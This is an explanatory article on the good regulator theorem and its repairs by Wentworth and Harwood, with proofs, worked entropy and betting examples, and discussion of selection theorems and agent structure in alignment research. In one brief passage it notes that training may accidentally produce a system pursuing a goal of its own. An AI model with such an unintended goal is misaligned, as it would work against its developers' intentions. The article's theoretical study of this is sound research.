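# Roger Conant's Good Regulator Theorem in AI Alignment Theory

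## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

The good regulator theorem is a short result from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in a nine-page paper whose title summarizes it, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a nervous system. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, came to the theorem to learn whether controlling something well requires a model of it. If it does, they would know before anyone built a sufficiently capable AI system that it would contain a model of the world, which people might be able to find and read.

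The 1970 proof does not deliver that yes. It establishes something narrower, about when a regulator has any reason to toss coins.

Conant worked in the Department of Information Engineering at the University of Illinois's Chicago campus and had studied under Ashby. He is not the herpetologist of the same name. Ashby had come to cybernetics from psychiatry. According to the University of Illinois Archives, he joined the university's Urbana-Champaign campus in 1960, after writing two influential books, *Design for a Brain* and *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The year before the theorem appeared, Conant's *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969) tied regulation to the information shared between a regulator and the system working against it. In their joint paper, Conant and Ashby asked whether modelling was a necessary part of regulation. They had airports and brains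 in mind and did not discuss artificial intelligence.

The paper has more than 1,700 citations, and the physicist James Crutchfield wrote a modern commentary on it, *Requisite Complexity*, for a collection of foundational papers in complexity science. The paper is hard to read. The mathematician John Baez, quoted in a comment under John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), got stuck on the nonstandard notation, could not find a clear statement of the hypotheses and conclusion, and stated a guess at the theorem's core instead. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), posted on LessWrong, the web forum where much alignment theory appears, is probably the clearest account of the proof.

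### The setup

The theorem concerns three variables. S is the random state of the system, the part of the world the regulator responds to. R is the regulator's action. Z is the outcome, which R and S determine through a fixed function, Z = ψ(R,S). In one of the 1970 paper's examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. S covers the bird and the gun, R covers what goes on in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

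A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the regulator turns what it observes into an action. Formally it is a conditional distribution p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Entropy measures in bits how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z))

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin. Conant and Ashby need only these two notions. Later work on the theorem adds two more, which help show what the original lacks. A posterior is the probability distribution over the system's states given what the regulator has observed. Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

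Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal when it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as small as possible. They considered other criteria, including whether the outcome always falls in a set G of good outcomes, but preferred entropy because it also works when one can only sort outcomes into kinds, like the species of fish in a trawl. They then ask for the simplest optimal regulator, where "simplest" means only that it has no unnecessary randomness. If two actions lead to the same outcome in some state, a regulator that tosses a coin between them does exactly as well as one that always picks the same action, so the coin toss adds unnecessary complexity.

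One assumption is easy to miss. The policy assigns an action to every state of S, which means that the regulator observes S perfectly.

### The lemma and the final step

The main step in the proof is a lemma showing that, under an entropy-minimising policy, each state of the system leads to exactly one outcome.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a policy minimises the entropy of Z, but in some state it sometimes picks r1, which produces z1, and sometimes picks r2, which produces a different outcome, z2. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other moves probability between z1 and z2 and leaves the probability of every other outcome unchanged. If the shift favours whichever of the two is already more likely overall, the distribution of Z becomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. The original policy therefore did not minimise entropy.

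Daniel Scholten's primer on the theorem uses one line of calculus to show that making a lopsided distribution more lopsided lowers its entropy. Let the likelier outcome have probability a and the other b, and move an amount δ from the second to the first. As δ increases, entropy changes at the rate log((b − δ)/(a + δ)), which is negative because b − δ is smaller than a + δ. To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assume that all optimal policies produce the same distribution of outcomes, but the argument works without that assumption.

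The lemma still permits a regulator to randomise between actions that produce the same outcome. A simpler regulator uses only one of those actions in each state, with probability one. The outcomes do not change, so neither does H(Z). Every probability in the resulting policy is zero or one, so the policy is a function h from S to R. This proves the theorem that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state.

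Harwood gives an example with three equally likely states. In s1, action r1 leads to outcome z1 and action r2 leads to z3. One regulator tosses a fair coin between r1 and r2 in s1, and always produces z1 in the other two states. Outcome z1 then has probability 5/6 and z3 has probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses r1 in s1 instead, z1 becomes certain and the entropy falls to 0. Another regulator tosses its coin in s2, between r2 and r3, which both lead to z1. The outcome entropy is already 0, and only the simplicity requirement rules this regulator out.

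A quicker argument uses some optimisation theory. Entropy is a concave function, and the possible policies form a polytope whose corners are the deterministic ones. A concave function on a polytope always attains its minimum at a corner. Conant and Ashby conclude that anyone looking for the best regulator need search only among the mappings from S to R. With three states and three actions, there are 27 of them. This result is useful, but it is not obviously about models.

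### From a mapping to a model

Conant and Ashby get from a mapping to a model largely by definition. They write in the abstract that a maximally successful and simple regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". In ordinary mathematical usage, an isomorphism runs both ways and preserves structure, so one could reconstruct the system from the regulator, but their proof supplies a mapping in only one direction. They spend several pages on rival definitions of isomorphism and admit that one might seem able to make a title like theirs true "simply by adjusting the definitions". They then settle on a sense in which a regulator is a model of a system if applying the mapping h to what the system does gives what the regulator does.

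The proof allows h to be constant. Suppose that action r1 yields z1 whatever the state of the system. A regulator that always chooses r1 achieves zero entropy with no randomness, so it is a simplest optimal regulator and the theorem applies to it. Yet it needs no sensor, and its actions reveal nothing about S. Harwood does not think it sensible to call such a regulator a model of the system, which seems right.

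The definition also excludes some regulators whose actions reveal the system's state. Conant and Ashby comment that some optimal regulators are not models, and that these are all unnecessarily complex. But a regulator might toss a coin to choose between r1 and r2 in one state and between r3 and r4 in another, where the coin never affects the outcome. Its actions would reveal the state perfectly, yet it would not count as a model under the paper's definition, even though the regulator that always chooses r1 does.

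The assumption of perfect observation further weakens the theorem. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits. If the regulator can observe only the first five, the 1970 theorem does not apply. Where the theorem does apply, the posterior is trivial because it always puts probability one on the true state. People want models largely to infer what they cannot observe, and a regulator that observes the whole state has nothing left to infer. Wentworth's repair of the theorem starts from this problem.

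Harwood adds that the theorem is behavioural. It relates the regulator's inputs to its outputs, so any internal mechanism that produces the right outputs satisfies the theorem, even a lookup table. Conant and Ashby therefore go well beyond their proof when they conclude that the brain must model its environment. A brain does not observe the full state of its surroundings, and even if it did, the theorem would not describe its internal mechanism.

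A "good" regulator is not necessarily useful. Scholten's example is a thermostat that drives a room to 350°F with near certainty. It scores well because the outcome has very low entropy, even though the heat would kill the occupants. The thermostat would have failed if Conant and Ashby had kept the set G of good outcomes as their criterion.

### Why the probabilities matter

The best deterministic function for the regulator can depend on the probability distribution over S. An earlier version of Harwood's explainer incorrectly stated that changing this distribution would not change the optimal regulator. The current version correctly states that such a change does not affect the *properties* of a good regulator, which remains deterministic.

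Suppose that in s1 the regulator can bring about either z1 or z2, while s2 forces z1 and s3 forces z2. The only decision is what to do in s1. If the three states have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, choosing z1 gives it a total probability of 0.7, and choosing z2 splits the outcomes evenly. Swapping the probabilities of s2 and s3 reverses which choice makes the outcome more predictable.

| Probabilities of s1, s2, s3 | Entropy if the regulator picks z1 in s1 | Entropy if it picks z2 in s1 |
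|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |

In 1970, Conant and Ashby correctly inferred that a system whose statistics drift needs a time-varying model, because "as p(S) changes, the mapping h will change appropriately".

The best action in one state depends on what happens in the others because entropy is a property of the whole distribution of outcomes. A regulator that maximised expected utility could instead treat each state separately, and in s1 it would bring about whichever outcome had higher utility, however often s2 and s3 occurred. When minimising entropy, the environment's statistics affect which mapping a designer or a selection process should choose, but the regulator can then apply that mapping without storing any probabilities, so it need not contain a model of those statistics.

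### The thermostat objection

Control theorists have a more basic complaint about the theorem's setup. Harwood's explainer introduces it with a thermostat that measures fluctuations in the outside temperature (S) and switches on heating or cooling (R) to control the temperature of the room (Z). In the comments, Richard Kennaway objected that an ordinary room thermostat senses Z and has no access to S. Kennaway concluded that the theorem misses every control system that senses the variable it controls. A commenter on Harwood's January 2025 post made the same point, writing that a room thermostat holds whatever temperature the user sets "without modelling or learning anything", and asked for one practical example of a system to which the theorem does apply.

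Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model and granted that the theorem is of little use for building thermostats. Harwood's interest comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they work, where narrowing the range of outcomes is part of pursuing a goal. A thermostat could average 25°C by letting the temperature vary evenly between −25°C and 75°C, but a better one would keep it close to 25°C. The commenter still objected that a thermostat holding the room tightly around 40°C has equally low entropy and is useless.

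Readers of the 2024 explainer suggested a few practical examples. A dishwasher runs its cycle without checking the plates, and some robots estimate their position from how far their wheels have turned, without measuring it. Such devices act without sensing the result, as the 1970 diagram requires, but they are a small part of what engineers mean by control.

Conant and Ashby anticipated the objection. They distinguish error-controlled regulation, which responds once something has started to go wrong, from cause-controlled regulation, which responds to the disturbance itself. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Sensors in the skin detect cold air sooner, so the cow can respond before its blood temperature drops. Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because, they argue, it can never bring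 the entropy of the outcome to zero, and they say they will deal with cause control from then on. They later maintain that the theorem covers both, since an error-controlled regulator still receives information about the disturbance through S.

A thermostat fits the theorem loosely if S is the present temperature reading and Z is the temperature a moment later. The theorem then requires the heater's setting, R, to be a fixed function of the reading. "On below 20°C, otherwise off" is such a function, but nobody would call it a model of a house. The fit is loose because weather and open windows also affect the next temperature, whereas the 1970 setup requires R and S alone to determine the outcome.

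The commenters disagreed partly over the word "good". Kennaway pointed to precision temperature controllers, which sense only the temperature itself and compute a correction from the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Their manuals don't mention any model of the surroundings. Another commenter answered that such controllers are not optimal in general, and that the theorem concerns only optimal regulators. That is correct, and it answers the objection to the proof, but it doesn't justify the title, which most readers will take to cover a thermostat that works well. The theorem also doesn't settle whether the best possible thermostat would need a model of the house, because such a thermostat must act on incomplete information, and the 1970 setup includes no regulator that does.

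## Wentworth's repair: when a regulator must store a model

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, posted *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* in February 2021. He wrote that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. He argued that the paper's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. Conant and Ashby prove only that the best noise-free regulator behaves like one that works out the system's state and then acts on it.

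Wentworth also noticed that Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that must choose its action based on an input X, but then, without saying so, analyze one that reads the state S directly. With S as its input, a regulator that copies S to its output counts as a model, however complex the system is. Wentworth's repair begins by restoring X as the regulator's input.

### Acting on evidence about the state

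Suppose X contains enough information to work out S exactly. X might be a camera image and S the position of a ball in it, so that many images, taken in different light, show the ball in the same place. The 1970 proof still works, but its conclusion is now that the simplest entropy-minimising regulator does the same thing whenever the ball is in the same place, whatever the light. This is a slightly better notion of a model, because the regulator now has something to ignore, and Wentworth thinks it is what Conant and Ashby intended. But the result still requires X to determine S completely.

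To drop that requirement, Wentworth changes the goal. The regulator now maximises expected utility, where u(z) is the utility of outcome z, and X may leave S uncertain. The best it can achieve is

Σ P(x) · max [ Σ u(z) P(z|r,s) P(r|x) P(s|x) ]

The outer sum runs over inputs, and the inner sum runs over actions, states and outcomes. The regulator picks P(r|x) to make the bracket as large as possible, and it can do this separately for each input because each has its own bracket. Inside the bracket, x appears only in the policy P(r|x), which the regulator chooses, and in the posterior P(s|x). Two inputs with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem. Responding to them differently would gain the regulator nothing, and Wentworth counts the difference as unnecessary complexity, as Conant and Ashby did with needless randomization. So the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the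 posterior.

For example, if a blood test and a scan would leave a doctor with the same probabilities for every diagnosis, the doctor should prescribe the same treatment after either. The result improves on the 1970 theorem because it covers regulators that have something left to infer. But as Harwood points out in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, it is still a result about behaviour, so a lookup table could satisfy it too.

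### Utility or entropy

Wentworth described the switch from entropy to utility as a move to a more familiar goal, not the correction of a mistake. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments and gave an example similar to Scholten's overheated room. If a city's streets tend to fill with garbage, a regulator that does nothing counts as "good" because the outcome never varies, while one that tries to clear the garbage and only sometimes succeeds counts as worse. Turner also quoted Baez saying that he couldn't follow the paper. Turner guessed that the paper had collected 1,317 citations by then because people read the confident title, saw the citation count and assumed that somebody else had checked the proof.

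Wentworth replied that entropy is more flexible than it looks. If random coin flips are attached to each outcome, with more flips for worse outcomes, a regulator that minimises entropy will avoid bad outcomes because they are noisy. Another commenter found that this needs a correction term, because the spread of the original outcomes also adds to the total entropy. Turner accepted that the construction should work without the 1970 assumptions of full observation and a deterministic outcome, but he still thought the original paper was awful, and Wentworth agreed.

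Wentworth did not know whether an entropy-minimising regulator with incomplete information would also depend only on the posterior. As in the 1970 setup, such a regulator cannot solve for each input separately, because several low-entropy distributions can mix into a high-entropy one.

Suppose X is equally likely to be a or b. After a, outcome z1 is certain. After b, the regulator can either make z2 certain or take a gamble that gives z1 with probability 0.9 and z2 with probability 0.1. For b alone, making z2 certain is better, with an entropy of 0 bits against 0.47 for the gamble. Over both inputs, however, choosing z2 makes the two outcomes equally likely, for an entropy of 1 bit, while the gamble makes z1 95% likely, for an entropy of 0.29 bits. The best response to b therefore depends on what happens after a. Wentworth thought this resembled the problems of embedded agency, the study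 of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

Harwood proved in January 2025 that the result holds anyway. Suppose that on some input x the regulator picks r1 with probability q and r2 otherwise. Keep its behaviour on all other inputs fixed. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always picked r1 on x, and let B be the distribution if it always picked r2. The actual distribution is a mixture of A and B, and because entropy is concave,

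H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B)

If A has lower entropy than B, the regulator should always pick r1, and if B has lower entropy, it should always pick r2. If their entropies are equal but the distributions differ, either action alone does better than any mixture. If A and B are the same distribution, the coin toss makes no difference and adds unnecessary complexity. So a good regulator responds to each input with a single action.

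Harwood then sketches why two inputs with the same posterior must get the same action, and the details are easy to fill in. If x and x′ give the same probabilities for S, any given action has the same consequences after either, so they can be treated as a single input. A regulator that picks r1 after x and r2 after x′ is in effect choosing at random between them on that combined input, so the argument above applies. The best action for a given posterior can depend on what happens after other inputs, but the regulator still needs nothing from X beyond the posterior. Harwood's version also allows the outcome to be random even when R and S are fixed, which the 1970 setup did not.

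### Remembering for a problem not yet known

Wentworth's main theorem concerns what a regulator stores. The regulator first receives X and keeps only a summary of it, the memory M. Later it receives Y and chooses its action based on M and Y. Y determines which decision problem the regulator faces, or in Wentworth's terms, which game it will play, but provides no information about S.

If the regulator knew the problem in advance, it could decide what to do as soon as it saw X and store only that decision. It can't do that when Y might pose any of several problems. A driver who studies a map at home but learns the destination only on the road needs to have memorised more than one route. Wentworth compares this with an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained systems that are themselves optimisers. A training process cannot store the right action for every situation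 if it lacks information that will arrive only later, so it may instead produce a system that searches for good actions once that information arrives.

The theorem, which readers have named the Gooder Regulator Theorem, has four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one part, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from X until it decides.
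3. Storing information is costly, so M contains as little as possible while still allowing optimal decisions.
4. The set of problems is rich enough. Whenever two inputs x and x′ give different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best action after x differs from the best action after x′.

Therefore, M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′), so M and the posterior are isomorphic in the sense that each determines the other.

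For the proof, a strategy is the regulator's complete plan after seeing x, with an action for every possible y. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that each input has only one optimal strategy.

Take two inputs with equal posteriors. The expected utility of a strategy after x is

Σ P(y) P(s|x) P(r|x,y) P(z|r,s,y) u(z)

summed over everything except x. Apart from the strategy itself, the only term containing x is the posterior. The two inputs therefore pose the same maximisation problem, which has one solution, so they get the same strategy. A memory that told them apart would hold information the regulator never uses, and condition 3 rules that out. Hence M(x) = M(x′).

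Now take two inputs, x and x′, with different posteriors. By condition 4, some value of Y requires different actions after x and x′. The regulator chooses its action using only M and Y. If M were the same after both inputs, then for that value of Y the regulator would act the same way after both and be wrong after at least one. An optimal regulator must therefore have M(x) ≠ M(x′).

If several strategies tie for best, the proof needs more bookkeeping, and it relies on the requirement to store as little as possible instead of on there being a single best strategy. Wentworth says the conclusion still holds.

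### An example with a coin

Let S be the result of a fair coin toss that the regulator can't see. X consists of two independent readings of the coin, each correct with probability 0.8. The regulator can later buy a bet that pays 1 unit if the coin landed heads. Y is the price of the bet, either 0.3 or 0.7. The regulator should buy whenever its probability of heads is higher than the price.

| Readings | Chance of these readings | Posterior for heads | Price 0.3 | Price 0.7 |
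|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.34 | 0.94 | Buy | Buy |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.5 | Buy | Decline |
| Both tails | 0.34 | 0.06 | Decline | Decline |

"Heads then tails" and "tails then heads" give the same posterior, so the regulator should discard the order of mixed readings. The three posteriors need three different strategies, so M needs three values. M then holds about 1.58 bits, compared with 1.90 bits for a full record of the readings.

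How much of a model the regulator must store depends on the problems it might face. If the price is always 0.3, the regulator buys unless both readings are tails. M then needs only two values and about 0.92 bits, and it no longer distinguishes a posterior of 0.94 from one of 0.5. If the price is always 0.98, the regulator never buys and needs no memory, which makes it the constant regulator of the 1970 theorem.

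The requirement to store as little as possible matters just as much, because it rules out a regulator that merely records its input. Without it, different posteriors would still need different values of M, so one could still work out the posterior from M. But that would also be true of a regulator that recorded both readings in order and did its computation after it received the price. Its M would be a raw copy of X, which hardly anyone would call a model of the coin.

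Even a minimal M need not look like a belief. It could hold the labels "red", "green" and "blue", or the instructions "always buy", "buy only if cheap" and "never buy". Those instructions match the three posteriors one to one, so the theorem applies equally to a regulator that stores probabilities and one that stores plans.

The labels also don't reveal the probabilities. If each reading were correct with probability 0.9, the posteriors would be 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, but the regulator would sort the readings into the same three groups and follow the same strategies. A later commenter noted more generally that many different systems lead to the same optimal M, so the whole regulator, M together with its strategies, encodes the posterior. With only two prices, however, even the strategies don't determine the posteriors. If the price could be anything between 0 and 1, an observer could find the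 posterior by noting the price at which the regulator stops buying.

### Does it apply to neural networks?

The most enthusiastic response came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress. He said he lacked the training to judge the mathematics, but found it "quite amazing" that one could prove, at least under plausible conditions, that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. He wanted somebody to turn the post into a paper, but acknowledged that he might be making too much of it.

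In Kokotajlo's sketch of how this might work, training gradually favours the parts of a network that make nearly optimal decisions, and those parts will have to compress early information and keep it for later. Wentworth said the sketch was basically correct. For any particular network, someone would have to specify which parts play the roles of S, X, M and Y, but he expected that to be possible for most architectures in use.

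There is more than one way to assign those roles. Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, took the training data as X, the network's weights as M and a new image to classify as Y. M could also be the network's internal activity partway through a task, with the earlier part of a conversation as X and the next question as Y. The theorem would then be about the information the network holds during a task, rather than what it has learned in training. Under either assignment, the theorem applies only if the network meets its conditions.

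Trained networks aren't optimal, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a regulator that is only close to optimal. Suppose the price of the bet is 0.7 only once in a hundred rounds. A regulator that treats mixed readings like two heads will sometimes buy when it shouldn't, but it loses only about 0.2% of its expected winnings. It needs only two memory values, but it no longer distinguishes a posterior of 0.94 from one of 0.5. Condition 4 requires only that a revealing problem exist, however rare, but a problem that rare may have little effect on training.

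Minimality looks even harder to satisfy. Ordinary training rewards a network for low error but does not penalize it for each bit it retains. Limited memory creates pressure to discard irrelevant detail only when space is short. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, can also use stored activity from every earlier word in their input, which is closer to recording X than to compressing it through a bottleneck.

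Richness is the most plausible of the conditions for a system that faces many different questions, though probably not in the strict form that the proof needs. Kokotajlo conceded that no training set is likely to make every difference in the posterior matter. He proposed a weaker version, in which the network stores whatever information has mattered to its performance so far in training. This seems sensible, but Wentworth did not prove it. Under it, a regulator that has only ever received a price of 0.3, and has kept only the information useful at that price, will lack what it needs when the price is 0.7. Another commenter similarly warned that a regulator with only approximate knowledge of its future inputs should keep some spare information.

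Kokotajlo's reading is therefore too strong if "provable" means that the theorem applies to networks as people train them. The theorem does give a reason to expect models in systems that have to prepare for many possible problems with little memory. In a reply called *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student worried that readers would find such results trivial. The proof is short, and statisticians have long known that the posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest summary of data that keeps everything relevant to an unknown quantity. Wentworth mainly contributed a setup in which a regulator has to store the posterior.

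The theorem also leaves out much of what people usually mean by a world model. M encodes beliefs about the *state* of the system, not the laws by which it changes. In the coin example, M might record that heads is 94% likely, but it doesn't record that each reading is correct with probability 0.8. That fact was used to set the rule for turning readings into memories, which the theorem takes as given. Similarly, a chess player who looks away from the board has to remember where the pieces are. The theorem is about that memory, not the player's knowledge of how a knight moves. One can get around this limit by counting unknown laws as part of S, as Shah's reading of the weights would allow, but then the later problems must be varied enough to make every difference between possible laws matter.

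Wentworth told Kokotajlo that he did not plan to write the paper himself. The theorem had been a side project, and he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment, not only its input-output behaviour.

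## Selection theorems and the step from behaviour to structure

Seven months after repairing the theorem, Wentworth made it part of a larger research programme. In *Selection Theorems* (2021) he asked what the "type signature" of an agent is. In programming, a type signature states what kinds of data a function takes in and returns. Wentworth's version covers an agent's representation, interfaces and embedding. Representation is what the agent's main parts are and what data structures could stand for them. Interfaces are what passes between those parts, and between the agent and its environment. Embedding is how this abstract description relates to the neurons or computer chips that make up the agent.

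Even the type signature of a goal is unclear. Theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, but models differ on whether the function applies to the outcomes of bets, states of the world, or whole histories. Wentworth thinks human goals are instead about things in people's own models of the world.

A selection theorem is a result about which type signatures a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, machine-learning training or competition for profit. The theorem can describe the best strategies without mentioning selection, but a separate argument is then needed to show that the process finds them.

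The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, is a good example. Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any share of their wealth on heads, at even odds, with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, but it ends in ruin the first time the coin lands tails. Staking 20% maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and with probability 1 it gives the highest long-run growth rate. After enough rounds, the bettors who do best will be the ones who bet as though they cared about log wealth, although, as Wentworth notes in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, this is no reason why anyone *should* care about it.

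### Where the regulator theorem fits

Coherence theorems are the most common foundation for theoretical models of agents. Wentworth takes them to show that a strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility if no other strategy dominates it, that is, does at least as well in every case and better in some. He discusses these theorems alongside the Gooder Regulator Theorem, which covers a different part of an agent's type signature.

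| | Coherence theorems | Gooder Regulator Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | A utility function and a probability distribution | A probability distribution |
| Interfaces | Both apply to the outcomes of bets that the environment offers | The distribution is over the system's states, and inputs update it |
| Embedding | The agent behaves as if it had these parts | The agent has a separate memory, which the theorem justifies calling a model |

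The coherence theorems do not specify what happens inside the agent. They also typically assume something like money, and an agent with no internal state that affects its preferences. A financial market is the standard example of a system that nothing dominates, but it is not in general equivalent to a single maximiser of expected utility, because it has internal state that nobody can bet on. Wentworth suggested treating a market as a committee of utility maximisers, though he had proved this only for a version without probabilities. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that the theorems exist in the form people cite. It argues that no theorem shows that agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

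The Gooder Regulator Theorem leaves out goals, since it takes the utility function as given. It comes closer to describing the inside of an agent, but partly by assumption, because its setup already includes a separate memory. Wentworth also goes beyond the proof when he writes that the system's internal structure includes "an explicit Bayesian world model", since a memory of arbitrary labels would satisfy the theorem.

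### What the programme is for

In his first draft of a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah described selection theorems as a way to predict the properties of the agents people build. Wentworth replied that he expected the most important use to be understanding humans. Inferring a person's values from their behaviour requires further assumptions, because somebody who loses a game of chess may have wanted to lose, or may have wanted to win and played badly. A theorem about what evolution favours might supply those assumptions.

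Wentworth thought the next most important use of selection theorems was in dealing with agents that training produces by accident. A developer who rewards a network for high scores may end up with a system that pursues some goal of its own. Selection theorems might show which training pressures produce such systems, and what to look for inside a network to find one. Wentworth expected good enough theorems to get researchers "most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment". Shah was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI, but thought the programme more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed.

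The existing theorems don't yet justify that much optimism. If evolution eliminates dominated strategies, the coherence theorems seem to imply that humans maximise expected utility, and humans don't. Wentworth blames the theorems' assumptions, which he thinks are too strong for creatures with internal state. This seems right, but agents trained by machine learning often have internal state too, as he told Shah. A valid selection theorem can therefore still give the wrong prediction about the systems people care about.

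### Objections to the programme

DragonGod, a LessWrong user who described themselves as "an aspiring selection theorist", wrote the longest review of Wentworth's post. They compared selection theorems with a result about sorting. Any algorithm that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as n log n, whatever computer runs it. DragonGod hoped for safety guarantees that would likewise hold regardless of the details of an AI system.

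But DragonGod doubted that "agent" was the right category. Describing a calculator as an agent doesn't help anyone predict what it will display. Base language models, trained only to predict text, are powerful but also fit the description poorly. If such systems turn out to matter most, theorems about agents may not apply to them. DragonGod instead proposed theorems about "artifacts", meaning anything an optimisation process produces.

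Wentworth's programme has some room for this objection, since one of its questions is whether a system has well-defined goals or a world model at all. The Gooder Regulator Theorem might apply to a base model if accurate prediction is treated as the utility. The objection is stronger against coherence theorems, which describe every system in terms of preferences over bets. It matters less for language models that developers further train to carry out tasks.

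Charlie Steiner asked why a system should have one correct type signature. Sometimes it is useful to model people as believing propositions, and sometimes as assigning probabilities. Steiner thought researchers would choose between such models based on what they needed them for, such as comparing how two models rate the same possible future. Wentworth answered that a system might not fit the kind of description a researcher wants. For example, if a model's probability distribution has two separate peaks, a single best estimate with a margin of error may fall between them, where the truth almost certainly isn't. Wentworth is right that some descriptions fit a system badly, but more than one may still fit well, so Steiner's question about how to choose among the good ones remains.

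A couple of years after the post appeared, Thomas Kwa wrote that he still considered it valuable but hadn't seen much research on selection theorems since. He wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at the time. More work has appeared since his comment, much of it on how to get from an agent's behaviour to its structure.

### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, posed that question in 2019, asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. According to *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, the question became popular when Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty for progress. Another Dovetail page, *Behavior versus structure*, explains why the answer matters for safety. A system that behaves like an agent on tested inputs may not do so on others, but if it has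 the structure of an agent, its agent-like behaviour will generalise.

The regulator theorems don't settle whether behaviour implies structure. The versions without a separate memory are purely behavioural, as Harwood notes in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

Alex Altair tried to make the problem precise in *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* (2024), after leading a small team on it at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Altair provisionally defines agent structure as having three parts: a world model that updates on observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that picks the preferred result. The problem is to determine how much of this structure policies must have if they are selected for performing well across many environments.

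A policy may not need an internal model to succeed in an easy environment. For example, a policy that always keeps to the left-hand wall will solve every maze without loops. Even in hard environments, any successful policy has an equivalent lookup table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations and has no other structure.

Altair suggests limiting the length of a policy's description. With two possible observations at each step, a table that covers 50 steps needs about a quadrillion rows for the last step alone. A much shorter policy that does equally well must compress the table, and its structure is whatever does the compressing. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the least agent structure a system could have, given its size, running time and performance. Altair would find a disproof equally exciting. The idea is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has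 defined "agent structure" precisely enough to measure it.

Without such a definition, researchers have proved results about things they can measure or construct: how much an agent's actions reveal about the state of its environment, how much its policy reveals about the environment's laws, and what beliefs an observer can consistently attribute to the agent.

### How much a controller must observe

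*When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling*, posted on LessWrong in December 2025, uses earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones to introduce a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. Earplugs reduce noise without responding to it, while noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound and play its inverse, so their output depends on the noise.

The theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let S be the state of the environment before a controller acts, R its action and Z the state afterwards. Then

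I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

where H(S|R) is the average entropy left in S once one knows R. If S is a random string of five bits, and the controller's action always reveals the first two, then learning the action reduces the entropy of S from 5 bits to 3. The mutual information is 2 bits. It is zero for a "blind" policy, whose action does not depend on the state.

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem is the inequality

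H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;R)

The left side is the entropy reduction the controller achieves. B is the largest reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution, given how the environment works.

The proof starts with the cases in which the controller chooses a particular action r. In those cases, the controller does exactly what a blind policy that always picks r would do if the state started with the distribution P(S|r), so it can't reduce entropy by more than B. Averaging over actions gives H(S|R) − H(Z|R) ≤ B. The inequality follows because H(S|R) equals H(S) − I(S;R), and H(Z|R) is at most H(Z), since knowing R can't increase the entropy of Z on average.

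The post illustrates the theorem with a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A player who sees none of the bits can only reduce the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first four bits and guesses that the last is 1 reduces it to 2.83, and a player who sees all five reduces it to 0.

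The sequel, *Proof Explained*, shows that B is 1 bit in this game. A blind player achieves that if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, and the player always enters 11111. So someone who observes only that a player has reduced the entropy by 2.17 bits can infer that the player's guesses share at least 1.17 bits with the computer's string. The guesses of the player who sees four bits actually share 4 bits with the string, so the bound can be quite loose.

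The theorem's bound applies to the total amount of information, not to each additional bit, so one more bit of observation can reduce the entropy by more than one bit. In the guessing game, seeing the fifth bit reduces the entropy by a further 2.83 bits.

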